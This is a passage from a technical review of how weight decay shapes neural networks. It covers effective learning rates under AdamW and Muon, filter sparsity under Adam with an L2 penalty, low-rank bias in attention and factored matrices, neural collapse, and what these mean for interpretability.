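$$\|w\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}},\qquad \text{angle per step}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

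where $\beta_1$, usually 0.9, sets how long Adam averages gradients. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a typical weight has size 0.07 and the vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step. Getting there takes on the order of $1/(2\eta\lambda)=5{,}000$ steps, so a short run with weak decay may never reach the balance.

Although the derivation treats gradients as random noise, Kosson and colleagues found that it predicted the rotation of normalised layers well in an image classifier and in a version of the language model GPT-2. However, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that a similar model did not accurately predict how the weight norm changes during real training, though its equilibrium value was still informative.

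An L2 penalty under Adam has a different equilibrium, in which the angle of rotation depends on the size of the gradients, so layers with different gradients turn at different speeds. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Kosson and colleagues found that these speeds varied roughly 30-fold between layers, whereas under AdamW they were similar. Forcing the layers to rotate evenly roughly closed the accuracy gap between the two methods.

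### Reproducing the benefit of decay without decay

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether the effective learning rate explains why decay helps normalised networks. Decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Decay could limit the function the network could learn only through the last layer, which had no batch normalisation, yet applying decay to that layer alone made little difference. They then trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled each layer to the norm it had in the decayed run. The rescaling changed the effective learning rate without changing the network's predictions at that moment, and it recovered almost all of the accuracy gain.

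Their other two mechanisms involve K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature. With K-FAC, decay approximately penalises how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. Decay also stops the weights from growing so large that damping, a stabilising term, outweighs the curvature estimate.

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko et al., 2023) extended the argument to networks that are not exactly scale-invariant. In image classifiers, which often make many passes through the data and can fit it perfectly, weight decay combined with a large learning rate keeps the training loss from falling to zero. The gradients therefore stay noisy, and D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise penalises the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. Test error depended mainly on $\eta\lambda$, the product of the learning rate and the decay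 coefficient. The benefit did not come from a small weight norm, since runs that ended with the same training loss and the same norm could still have different test errors.

Language models usually see each text about once, which leaves little room for overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the training loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, mostly near the end of training. They then trained the model without decay, using a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the ratio of learning rate to weight norm, $\eta/\|w\|$, from the run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. In the less precise bfloat16 format, the runs without decay diverged.

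### AdamW and Muon in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched runs much more precisely in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained language models whose learning rates and weight norms differed widely but whose ratio $\eta/\|w\|$ was the same at every step. The average gap between the loss curves was below 0.005 in all 26 comparisons, whereas changing only the random seed gave gaps of 0.011 to 0.016. The tests covered AdamW and two other optimisers, including Muon, which adjusts each update matrix so that its singular values are nearly equal.

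This precision depends on the normalisation layers. The average gap was 0.0023 in the standard model. Removing the normalisation inside the attention layers and freezing the learned scales of the other normalisation layers raised it to 0.0184. Freezing the scales makes the network more scale-invariant, so exact scale invariance cannot be the full explanation.

If weight decay works mainly by controlling the norm of the weights, an optimiser can control that norm directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which fixes the norms of both the weights and the updates. On models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball needed 20–30% less training text than Muon with ordinary decay, by the paper's token-equivalent measure of speedup. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the training dynamics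 of a Hyperball-style optimiser by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule.

The weight norm can change during a run even when the decay coefficient $\lambda$ is constant. In the AdamW formula, the equilibrium norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so it falls as the learning rate falls. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the norm under Muon with a constant $\lambda$ dropped by about 60% from its peak. Making $\lambda$ proportional to the learning rate kept the norm nearly constant, which agrees with the rule in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* that the decay per step should scale with the square of the learning rate.

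Decay can also affect training long after it stops. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training. When they switched it off, the model's weight norms were 12–16% of those in a run without decay, and its loss was 0.26 higher. The model overtook that run after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower, with norms still only 60–66% as large. In smaller models, resetting the norms when decay ended removed most of the gain. However, faster turning of the weights is not always better, since starting the same amount of decay at 60% of training made the final loss worse.

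These studies compared losses but not features. Liu and colleagues warn that models with matching loss curves can still have different representations. The effective learning rate may therefore explain how weight decay affects the loss but not how it affects features.

### Filters that vanish under Adam

In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) measured features, mainly in a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters in total, each with batch normalisation and a ReLU. A filter is the convolutional counterpart of a neuron, a single set of weights that the network applies across the whole image. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several optimisers, using either an L2 penalty or decoupled decay. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its learned scale $\gamma$ was below 0.001.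 Setting these filters to zero did not affect the test error, and counting filters that never responded to any training image gave nearly the same totals, so the count measures neuron sparsity.

| Optimiser | Penalty | CIFAR-10 inactive | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 inactive | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | L2, 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD | decay, 0.0001 | 0% | 12.4% | 0% | 37.7% |
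| SGD | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam | none | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam | decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, the share of inactive filters on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the optimiser and the form of the penalty. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum could also produce inactive filters, but only with penalties strong enough to raise the error considerably.

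Mehta and colleagues trace the effect to selective filters, which respond to few images. A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so a selective filter rarely gets a gradient from the loss, while the penalty shrinks it at every step. Adam learned more selective filters than SGD did. Under a weak penalty, all the learned shifts in the sixth layer were negative with Adam, so every filter stayed off for at least half of its inputs. With SGD, some shifts were positive. Mehta and colleagues leave open why Adam has this tendency.

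An L2 penalty under Adam adds to the effect. When the loss gradient is close to zero, the penalty's gradient $\lambda w$ is all that enters Adam's running averages. Then $\hat m\approx\lambda w$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}\approx\lambda|w|$, and the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\approx\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

This is the fixed-size step of an L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ has cancelled out. With $\eta=0.001$ and the settings that Mehta and colleagues used, a weight of 0.1 shrinks tenfold within a few hundred steps, whereas decoupled decay of 0.0001 per step takes about 23,000. $\lambda$ cancels only once earlier, larger gradients no longer have much effect on $\hat v$. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that keeps the largest past value of $\hat v$, left 13% of filters inactive on CIFAR-100, compared with 47% for Adam.

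Batch normalisation cancels the effect of the length of a filter's weights, so the filter can become inactive only through the layer's scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On CIFAR-100, lowering the learning rate of $\gamma$ tenfold cut the share of inactive filters from 47% to 33%, while switching to leaky ReLUs cut it only to 41%.

The sparsity also depended on how much spare capacity the network had:

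- On CIFAR-100, raising the batch size from 20 to 160 images lowered the inactive share from 57% to 29%. In a larger batch, a selective filter is more likely to meet an image that activates it.
- Reducing most layers to a quarter of their width lowered the share from 70% to 23% on CIFAR-10, and from 46% to zero on CIFAR-100.
- On ImageNet, a much larger and harder image set, the share was at most 0.2%. A bigger network, VGG-16, lost about 7% of its filters there, but 86% on CIFAR-10.

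The filters that disappear are the rarely active ones, so activation sparsity can fall while neuron sparsity rises. The result also doesn't show that the surviving filters are easier to interpret, because selectivity here means only how few images activate a filter, and those images may not share a concept.

### How well the result holds elsewhere

In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) independently found the same effect. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and counted a neuron as removed if its input weight vector was shorter than $10^{-15}$. Adam with an L2 penalty removed 70% of the neurons. Momentum SGD removed none, and neither did Adam without a penalty. Networks that started with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 neurons ended with 291, 300 and 288, while networks with 100 or fewer kept them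 all. Yaguchi and colleagues also proved that, once a neuron gets no gradient from the loss, Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks its weights at a doubly exponential rate until they begin to oscillate near zero.

In one study on CIFAR-10, researchers could remove 53% of a convolutional network's parameters after training with Adam and an L2 penalty, but none after training with AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay. Mehta and colleagues found 40% of filters inactive with decoupled decay. The two groups used different networks and different tests for inactivity, so their results need not conflict. Both found that Adam with an L2 penalty makes more of the network inactive than decoupled decay does.

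The evidence that weight decay causes sparsity is weaker in transformers. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) tracked the share of dead neurons in small transformers. This share did not rise under momentum SGD and was higher under RMSprop, a relative of Adam. AdamW behaved much like Adam, so decoupled decay made no obvious difference.

Transformers also show strong activation sparsity, which has a different explanation. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, found that about 89% of the inputs to the ReLUs in a 124-million-parameter language model were negative, so the same share of activations was zero. They trace this to the first steps of training, when the later layers are still random and a positive activation adds a random contribution to the output. On average this raises the error, so gradient descent pushes activations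 down and makes the weights more negative. The drift appears even on random data and needs no weight penalty. Normalisation that subtracts the mean counteracts it, and only 44% of the ReLU inputs were negative in a convolutional network with batch normalisation. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting their mean. High activation sparsity in a transformer is therefore not evidence that weight decay caused it, and any effect of decay has to be measured against this baseline.

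### Separating decay from the learning rate

An experiment that varies weight decay also varies the effective learning rate. At the AdamW equilibrium, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 divides the weight norm by about 3.2 and makes the weights rotate about 3.2 times faster. If the features differ between the two settings, either change could be responsible.

Four training runs, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, could separate them:

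| Run | Weight decay | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | standard schedule |
| B | $\lambda$ | standard schedule |
| C | none | adjusted to match B's effective rate |
| D | $\lambda$ | adjusted to match A's effective rate |

If run C develops features like those of run B, and D like those of A, the effective learning rate explains the difference. If C resembles A and D resembles B, the shrinkage itself matters. Mehta and colleagues' account predicts the second pattern for the vanishing filters, at least in part. A filter that gets no gradient shrinks in run B but stays unchanged in run C, however high the learning rate.

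For AdamW and Muon, matching means keeping $\eta/\|w\|$ equal between runs at every step, separately for each weight matrix. Biases and normalisation scales should keep their original learning rate, because a higher rate would speed them up as well. Kosson and colleagues found that accuracy still varied with the size of the bias updates when they held $\eta\lambda$ fixed, which also fixed the equilibrium rotation of the weights. The runs need several random seeds, and they need 32-bit arithmetic because D'Angelo and colleagues saw training diverge without decay. Researchers should compare features at the end of training, since Arefin and colleagues found that the ranking of runs can reverse after decay stops.

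Arefin and colleagues removed differences in norm by holding every weight matrix at its initial norm, then replayed the relative step sizes from runs with and without early decay. The replays reproduced the benefit of early decay, with an advantage in loss of 0.022 to 0.023, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. Comparing features between two such replays would show how much step sizes affect them when weight norms are identical.

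## Weight decay and the number of directions a layer uses

A squared penalty can remove a ReLU neuron because the neuron's effect depends on the product of the lengths of its input and output weight vectors. When two weight matrices are multiplied with no nonlinearity between them, the same argument applies to each direction in which their product acts. The penalty removes the weak directions, so the product loses rank even if none of its entries is zero.

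### A penalty on singular values

For a matrix $W=AB^\top$, an L2 penalty on the factors is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$, where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Like any matrix, $W$ is a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, one for each singular value $\sigma_i$. Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$.

To produce one such term, $A$ needs a column along $u_i$ and $B$ needs a column along $v_i$, with lengths that multiply to $\sigma_i$. As with a neuron, the penalty is lowest when the two lengths are equal. Both are then $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$, and half the sum of their squares is $\sigma_i$. Adding up the terms gives

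$$\min_{AB^\top=W}\ \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)=\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

The sum on the right is the nuclear norm of $W$. It acts on singular values as an L1 penalty acts on weights. Suppose that the loss is $\frac12\|W-M\|^2$, where the target $M$ has singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and that $\lambda=0.5$. The penalty on $A$ and $B$ subtracts 0.5 from each singular value and stops at zero:

| | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_3$ | Effective rank |
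|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.07 |
| Squared penalty on $W$ itself | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| Squared penalty on $A$ and $B$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.57 |

A penalty on $W$ itself divides every singular value by 1.5, so their proportions and the effective rank do not change. A penalty on the two factors limits the number of directions without favouring any particular neuron, because rotating the hidden units between $A$ and $B$ changes neither the product nor the penalty.

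Researchers have used this equality since the 2000s to fill in matrices with missing entries. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, extend it from the best solution to every local minimum. Let $G$ be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. Wherever the gradients of the penalised loss vanish, $\lambda A=GB$ and $\lambda B=G^\top A$, so that

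$$A^\top A=\tfrac1\lambda A^\top GB=B^\top B.$$

This balance makes the squared penalty equal to the nuclear norm. With very small gradient steps, the difference $A^\top A-B^\top B$ shrinks exponentially for any loss function, at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before training converges. This matters for language models, whose training usually stops well short of a minimum.

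### More layers, stronger pressure

If $L$ matrices multiply each other, the cheapest arrangement gives each one a share $\sigma_i^{1/L}$ of a singular value $\sigma_i$. The squares then add up to $L\,\sigma_i^{2/L}$, so the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

This penalty is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, which raises singular values to an exponent below one. With two matrices, a direction of strength 0.2 adds one fifteenth as much to the penalty as a direction of strength 3. With four matrices it adds about a quarter as much, and with ten it adds more than half as much. As depth grows, weak directions add more penalty relative to their strength. In the limit, all nonzero directions add the same amount, so the penalty depends only on how many there are.

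Networks with ReLUs between their layers do not compute a single matrix product, so they need a different notion of rank. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022), Jacot defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest $k$ for which the function can be computed by mapping the input to $k$ numbers and then mapping those numbers to the output. For example, a function that sums its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum has bottleneck rank 1. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the function's derivative matrix at any input, and it is never larger than the bottleneck rank. Jacot proves that the smallest L2 penalty needed to compute a function, divided by the depth, ends up between these two ranks as the depth goes to infinity.

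Taken literally, this limit would be bad for learning. A network can fit any finite set of examples with bottleneck rank 1 by placing them at distinct points on a line and then mapping each point to its output. In an extremely deep network, weight decay would favor this solution even if the data varied in many independent ways. However, the depth at which this happens grows with the number of examples. Jacot reports in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) that training never reached such a solution. Deeper networks did converge to lower ranks, with the low-rank layers in the middle, but above 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero.

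### Attention matrices

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain matrices that are multiplied together directly. An attention layer moves information between the tokens of a text (words or parts of words) and consists of several heads. In each head, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ of the key and query matrices determines how strongly one token attends to another, and the product $PW_V$ of the projection and value matrices determines what information the first token receives. Each head uses a small number of dimensions, often 64, so both products have low rank relative to the embedding dimension even without a weight penalty.

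Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much further weight decay reduces the rank. Their pseudo-rank is the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the total. This measure is coarse, because in the worked example above it is two thirds both before and after the penalty, although one direction has vanished. They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, and vision transformers on ImageNet, varying AdamW's decay only in the attention layers. In both cases, stronger decay lowered the pseudo-ranks of both products, and the common setting of 0.1 already reduced them noticeably compared with no decay.

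They also examined the released weights of LLaMA 2 7B. The query and key matrices were nearly balanced, as were the value and projection matrices, and the squared penalty almost equalled the nuclear norm in every head. This matches the theory and shows that the penalty acted as a nuclear norm in this model, but it doesn't show how much rank the model lost.

Weight decay in the attention layers had a small effect on performance. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 11.63 without decay in these layers, 11.52 with decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25 (standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03). These runs used decay of 0.25 in the MLP layers, the ordinary neuron layers that alternate with attention. Raising the MLP decay from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay held at 0.1, had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

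The theory is weaker for AdamW than for an L2 penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW converged completely and the weights were small, it would settle where training with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda\epsilon$ would, where $\epsilon$ is Adam's small constant. With their language-model settings, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this strength is only $10^{-9}$, which could hardly explain the ranks they observed. Under AdamW, the measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the equilibrium argument.

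Later measurements do not fully agree. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured the same pseudo-rank in language models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families. In OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters, the default decay of 0.1 left both the query-key product and the value-projection product close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed above it, where performance also dropped sharply.

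Differences in the total amount of decay may explain part of the disagreement. At the peak learning rate, the decay per step ($\eta\lambda$) times the number of steps is about 10 for Kobayashi and colleagues' language models at $\lambda=0.1$, but only 0.6 for the shorter OLMo-2 runs, which is too little to erase even the random starting weights. But Han and colleagues also found near-full rank in the fully trained OLMo-2 model, which was trained on far more text, so the amount of decay cannot be the whole explanation.

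Some recent transformers also normalise the queries and keys, so the product argument no longer applies. Rescaling the query matrix then leaves the attention scores unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that L2 decay only rescales such a matrix, without changing the relative sizes of its singular values. It proposes subtracting from the singular values directly. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, this quickly collapsed the effective rank of the query and key matrices.

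In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tested a similar rule on larger language models. Their spectral decay subtracts approximately the same amount from every singular value of a weight matrix after each optimiser step. In a 257-million-parameter model, it cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and the validation loss rose by 1.10%. They also compressed a 500-million-parameter model by replacing its matrices with low-rank ones. Allowing a 4% rise in loss, they could compress it 1.89-fold after spectral decay but only 1.14-fold after ordinary decay. This gap suggests that ordinary decay does not remove most of the directions a model can do without.

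### Why a single matrix can lose rank under SGD

Weight decay can also lower the rank of a matrix that is not part of a direct product, through the way training accumulates updates. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is an outer product, the layer's input times an error signal, and has rank 1. The gradient from a batch of $B$ examples therefore has rank at most $B$. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, write the penalty as $\lambda\|W\|^2$, without the usual half, so each SGD step multiplies the weights by $1-2\eta\lambda$. After $n$ more steps,

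$$W_T=(1-2\eta\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n}+(\text{the last } n \text{ updates, partly decayed}).$$

The second part has rank at most $nB$, and the first part fades exponentially. The weights are thus close to a mixture of recent updates. Once the norm of $W$ has stabilised, the matrix, scaled to norm 1, is within a distance $\epsilon$ of one with rank at most

$$\frac{B\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

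The argument needs no assumptions about the data and does not require training to reach a minimum, but the bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with layers of 10,000 neurons, using a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.008$. For $\epsilon=0.3$, the bound is about 7,100. With a more common batch size of 128 and $\lambda=0.0005$, it would be 2.4 million, which is too large to constrain a layer of that size.

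The bound does predict whether each training setting raises or lowers the rank. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lowered the rank. Without decay, batch size made little difference. They found the same trends in other networks, including a small vision transformer. Most of these networks used batch normalisation, where stronger decay also raises the effective learning rate, so the experiments do not separate the effect of forgetting from that of faster rotation of the weights. Test accuracy improved only slightly as the rank fell.

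### Neural collapse

The activations of a classifier can also lose dimensions. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activations for all training examples of a class converge to a single point late in training. The points for different classes spread out symmetrically, at right angles to one another in networks without biases, and the final layer's weights line up with them. With ten classes, the last hidden layer then uses ten directions, however varied the inputs are.

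Weight decay helps cause neural collapse. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, study networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. They prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches a low training error and balances the linear layers, and that the representations of examples in the same class then move close together. Classes end up at right angles to each other only under a further condition, which they prove holds for solutions that are nearly optimal or remain stable at large learning rates.

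The pressure towards low rank can also work against the right angles. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, analyse the last few layers of a ReLU network and treat the activations that enter them as freely adjustable. With ten classes, full collapse in all these layers needs ten directions. Súkeník and colleagues construct a solution that needs only five. Five directions form ten pairs, so each class can have its own pair, and the last ReLU then turns these overlapping codes into ten independent ones. In general, $r$ directions are enough for $r(r-1)/2$ classes. They prove that this solution has a lower penalised loss than full collapse when there are at least three layers and ten classes, or at least four layers and six classes. Shrinking each class to one point remains optimal in the last layer.

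The five-direction solution has a lower rank and a smaller L2 penalty than full collapse, but it is harder to interpret. ReLU activations cannot be negative, and two non-negative vectors are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. Under full collapse, every active neuron therefore responds to exactly one class. In the five-direction solution, every active neuron in the intermediate layers responds to four of the ten classes. These neurons are polysemantic, assuming that the four classes have nothing in common.

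Training often produces low-rank solutions. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a convolutional network and trained the whole network with strong weight decay. In the third of these layers, the average activations of the ten classes had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. One MNIST run produced exactly the five-direction construction. When they trained only the simplified model, weaker decay gave higher ranks, and very weak decay sometimes gave full collapse. Wider layers also made full collapse more likely, even though its penalised loss was higher than that of the low-rank solutions.

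In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extend the result to cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. They argue that full collapse still appears so often because it takes up more of the loss surface than the alternatives.

### Fewer patterns, but not simpler ones

A low-rank layer gives a researcher fewer directions to inspect, but each direction may still be hard to understand. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the number of directions and the sparsity of each one separately. A bilinear MLP replaces the ReLU with a product of two linear functions, so that each hidden neuron computes $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. Any output of the layer is then a quadratic function of the input, $x^\top Qx$, with a symmetric matrix $Q$ that follows from the weights alone. Splitting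 $Q$ into eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_i$ gives

$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\mu_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

In an image classifier, each eigenvector can be viewed as a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue is the pattern's weight in the output. For the digit 5 in MNIST, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

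Pearce and colleagues varied AdamW's weight decay and the amount of random noise added to the training images. To count the entries of a list $a$ that matter, they used

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i|a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ for $k$ equal entries and gives little weight to small ones. For the singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 it is 1.76, and for 2.5, 0.5 and 0 it is 1.38. Applied to the eigenvalues, it estimates the number of important eigenvectors. Applied to the top five eigenvectors, it estimates how many pixels each one uses. They report the results as plots:

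| Change in training | Important eigenvectors | Pixels per eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | fewer | little change |
| More input noise | more | fewer |

Weight decay thus lowered the rank without making the individual patterns sparser, while noise made them sparser without lowering the rank. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise lowers the rank too, but their measurements contradict this. Noise also made the patterns easier to recognise by eye. Without it, the eigenvectors picked up stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had little effect on the patterns.

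The product structure can explain the effect of weight decay. A hidden neuron's contribution is a product of three sets of weights, $w$, $v$ and its output weights. When these are scaled to minimise the L2 penalty for a given neuron strength, the penalty grows with the two-thirds power of that strength. This favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones, and fewer neurons produce fewer eigenvectors. However, as in a ReLU layer, the penalty does not depend on the directions of $w$ and $v$, so it does not favour patterns with few pixels.

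Having fewer eigenvectors saves work, and Pearce and colleagues recommend weight decay to remove the long tail of unimportant ones. They also caution that an eigenvector need not be monosemantic, because eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other and a network's features may not be. The experiment covers one small layer trained on simple images. In bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were often enough to approximate the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature, but all these models used the same decay of 0.1, so it is unclear whether decay was responsible.

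Han and colleagues tested how accessible information is by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to detect the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. At every layer, the probes were generally more accurate in models trained with stronger decay. But a probe can combine all the neurons in a layer, so its accuracy does not show that any single neuron has become more selective. Han and colleagues did not vary rank separately from decay, and they describe the link as a correlation.

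### Rare features as weak directions

A direction can be weak because its feature is unimportant, but also because the feature is rare. Suppose that a linear network has to copy features from its input to its output, that each feature has size 1 when it is present, and that no two features occur together. A feature that appears in a share $p$ of the inputs contributes $\frac12p(1-w)^2$ to the average loss if the network copies it with strength $w$. If the network is a product of two matrices, the penalty adds $\lambda w$, and the best strength is $1-\lambda/p$, or zero when $p$ is below $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the copying strengths are:

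| Share of inputs with the feature | Penalty on a single matrix | Penalty on two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4% | 0.44 | 0 |

The rarest feature matters as much as the others when it is present, but the two-factor network drops it completely. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same threshold for any two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a network drops every direction in which the correlation between inputs and outputs is weaker than $\lambda$.

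Weak directions can also contain noise. Andriianov and colleagues replaced 60% of the labels in a small MNIST training set with random ones. Networks trained with spectral decay were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test images than networks trained with ordinary decay, and they memorised fewer of the wrong labels. A penalty on singular values has the same effect on a rare but real feature as on a chance pattern in the data if both are equally weak.

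The average loss doesn't reliably show which of the two a large model has lost. If a feature appears in one input out of 10,000, losing it hardly changes the average, so many rare features could have disappeared when the rank halved and the loss rose by 1.10%. Neither Andriianov and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues checked which features the missing directions had represented. In a nonlinear network, a feature can also survive without its own direction by sharing directions with others, as the ten classes did in Súkeník and colleagues' five-direction solution. Experiments on toy models show when weight decay makes a network drop its rare features instead.

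## When weight penalties align neurons with separate factors

An L2 penalty can remove neurons and directions from a layer, but it cannot on its own make each remaining neuron respond to a single factor of variation. In a layer without a nonlinearity, rotating the hidden units can make every neuron mix several factors without changing the network's function or its sum of squared weights. Weight penalties have still raised disentanglement scores in several experiments, but in each one another part of the model, such as a constraint that activity cannot be negative, favored single-factor neurons over rotated ones.

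### Rotations that the penalty ignores

Suppose that a hidden layer computes $Ax$ from the input $x$ and that the next layer multiplies the result by $B$. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R=I$, so

$$(BR^\top)(RA)=BA,\qquad \|RA\|^2+\|BR^\top\|^2=\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2.$$

Suppose the two inputs are colour and shape. Neurons with input weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respond to one input each. Rotating these weights by about 37 degrees gives $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, so both neurons respond to both inputs. The squared input weights add up to 2 in either case, and rotating the output weights to match keeps the network's output the same. Decoupled weight decay also favours neither network, since it shrinks all weights by the same proportion. Adam's updates do depend on the neurons' axes, because it sets a separate step size for each weight, but this does not favour axes that match the factors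 in the data.

A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a ReLU layer changes the function the network computes. The argument holds exactly for linear layers, such as the middle layer of many autoencoders.

### What a linear autoencoder recovers

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer of units called latents. In the linear case, an encoder matrix $E$ maps the input $x$ to the latents, and a decoder matrix $D$ maps the latents to an approximation $DEx$ of the input. Without a weight penalty, replacing $E$ with $GE$ and $D$ with $DG^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves the loss unchanged because $(DG^{-1})(GE)=DE$. Training therefore finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but not the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance within it.

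An L2 penalty on both matrices reduces this freedom to rotations. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin and colleagues (2019) prove that the penalty makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, and that the principal directions can then be recovered as the left singular vectors of the trained decoder. The penalty makes these directions distinguishable by shrinking them unequally. If the data have variance $s^2$ along a principal direction, the network reproduces that direction with strength $1-\lambda/s^2$, or zero if $s^2$ is below $\lambda$, the same rule as for rare features in a product of two matrices. With variances of 4 and 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the strengths are 0.875 and 0.5.

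The individual latents can still mix the directions. The decoder weights of the two latents along the two principal directions could be $(0.94,0)$ and $(0,0.71)$, or $(0.66,0.50)$ and $(-0.66,0.50)$. The squared weights sum to 1.375 in both decoders, and both autoencoders compute the same function.

*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao et al., 2020) shows that giving each latent a different penalty strength leads each one to represent a single principal direction, with more lightly penalised latents representing directions of higher variance. For example, if two latents have penalty strengths of 0.2 and 0.6, the lowest total loss is 1.23 when the first represents a direction with variance 4 and the second a direction with variance 1. Swapping the directions raises the lowest loss to 1.47. Training approaches the better arrangement slowly.

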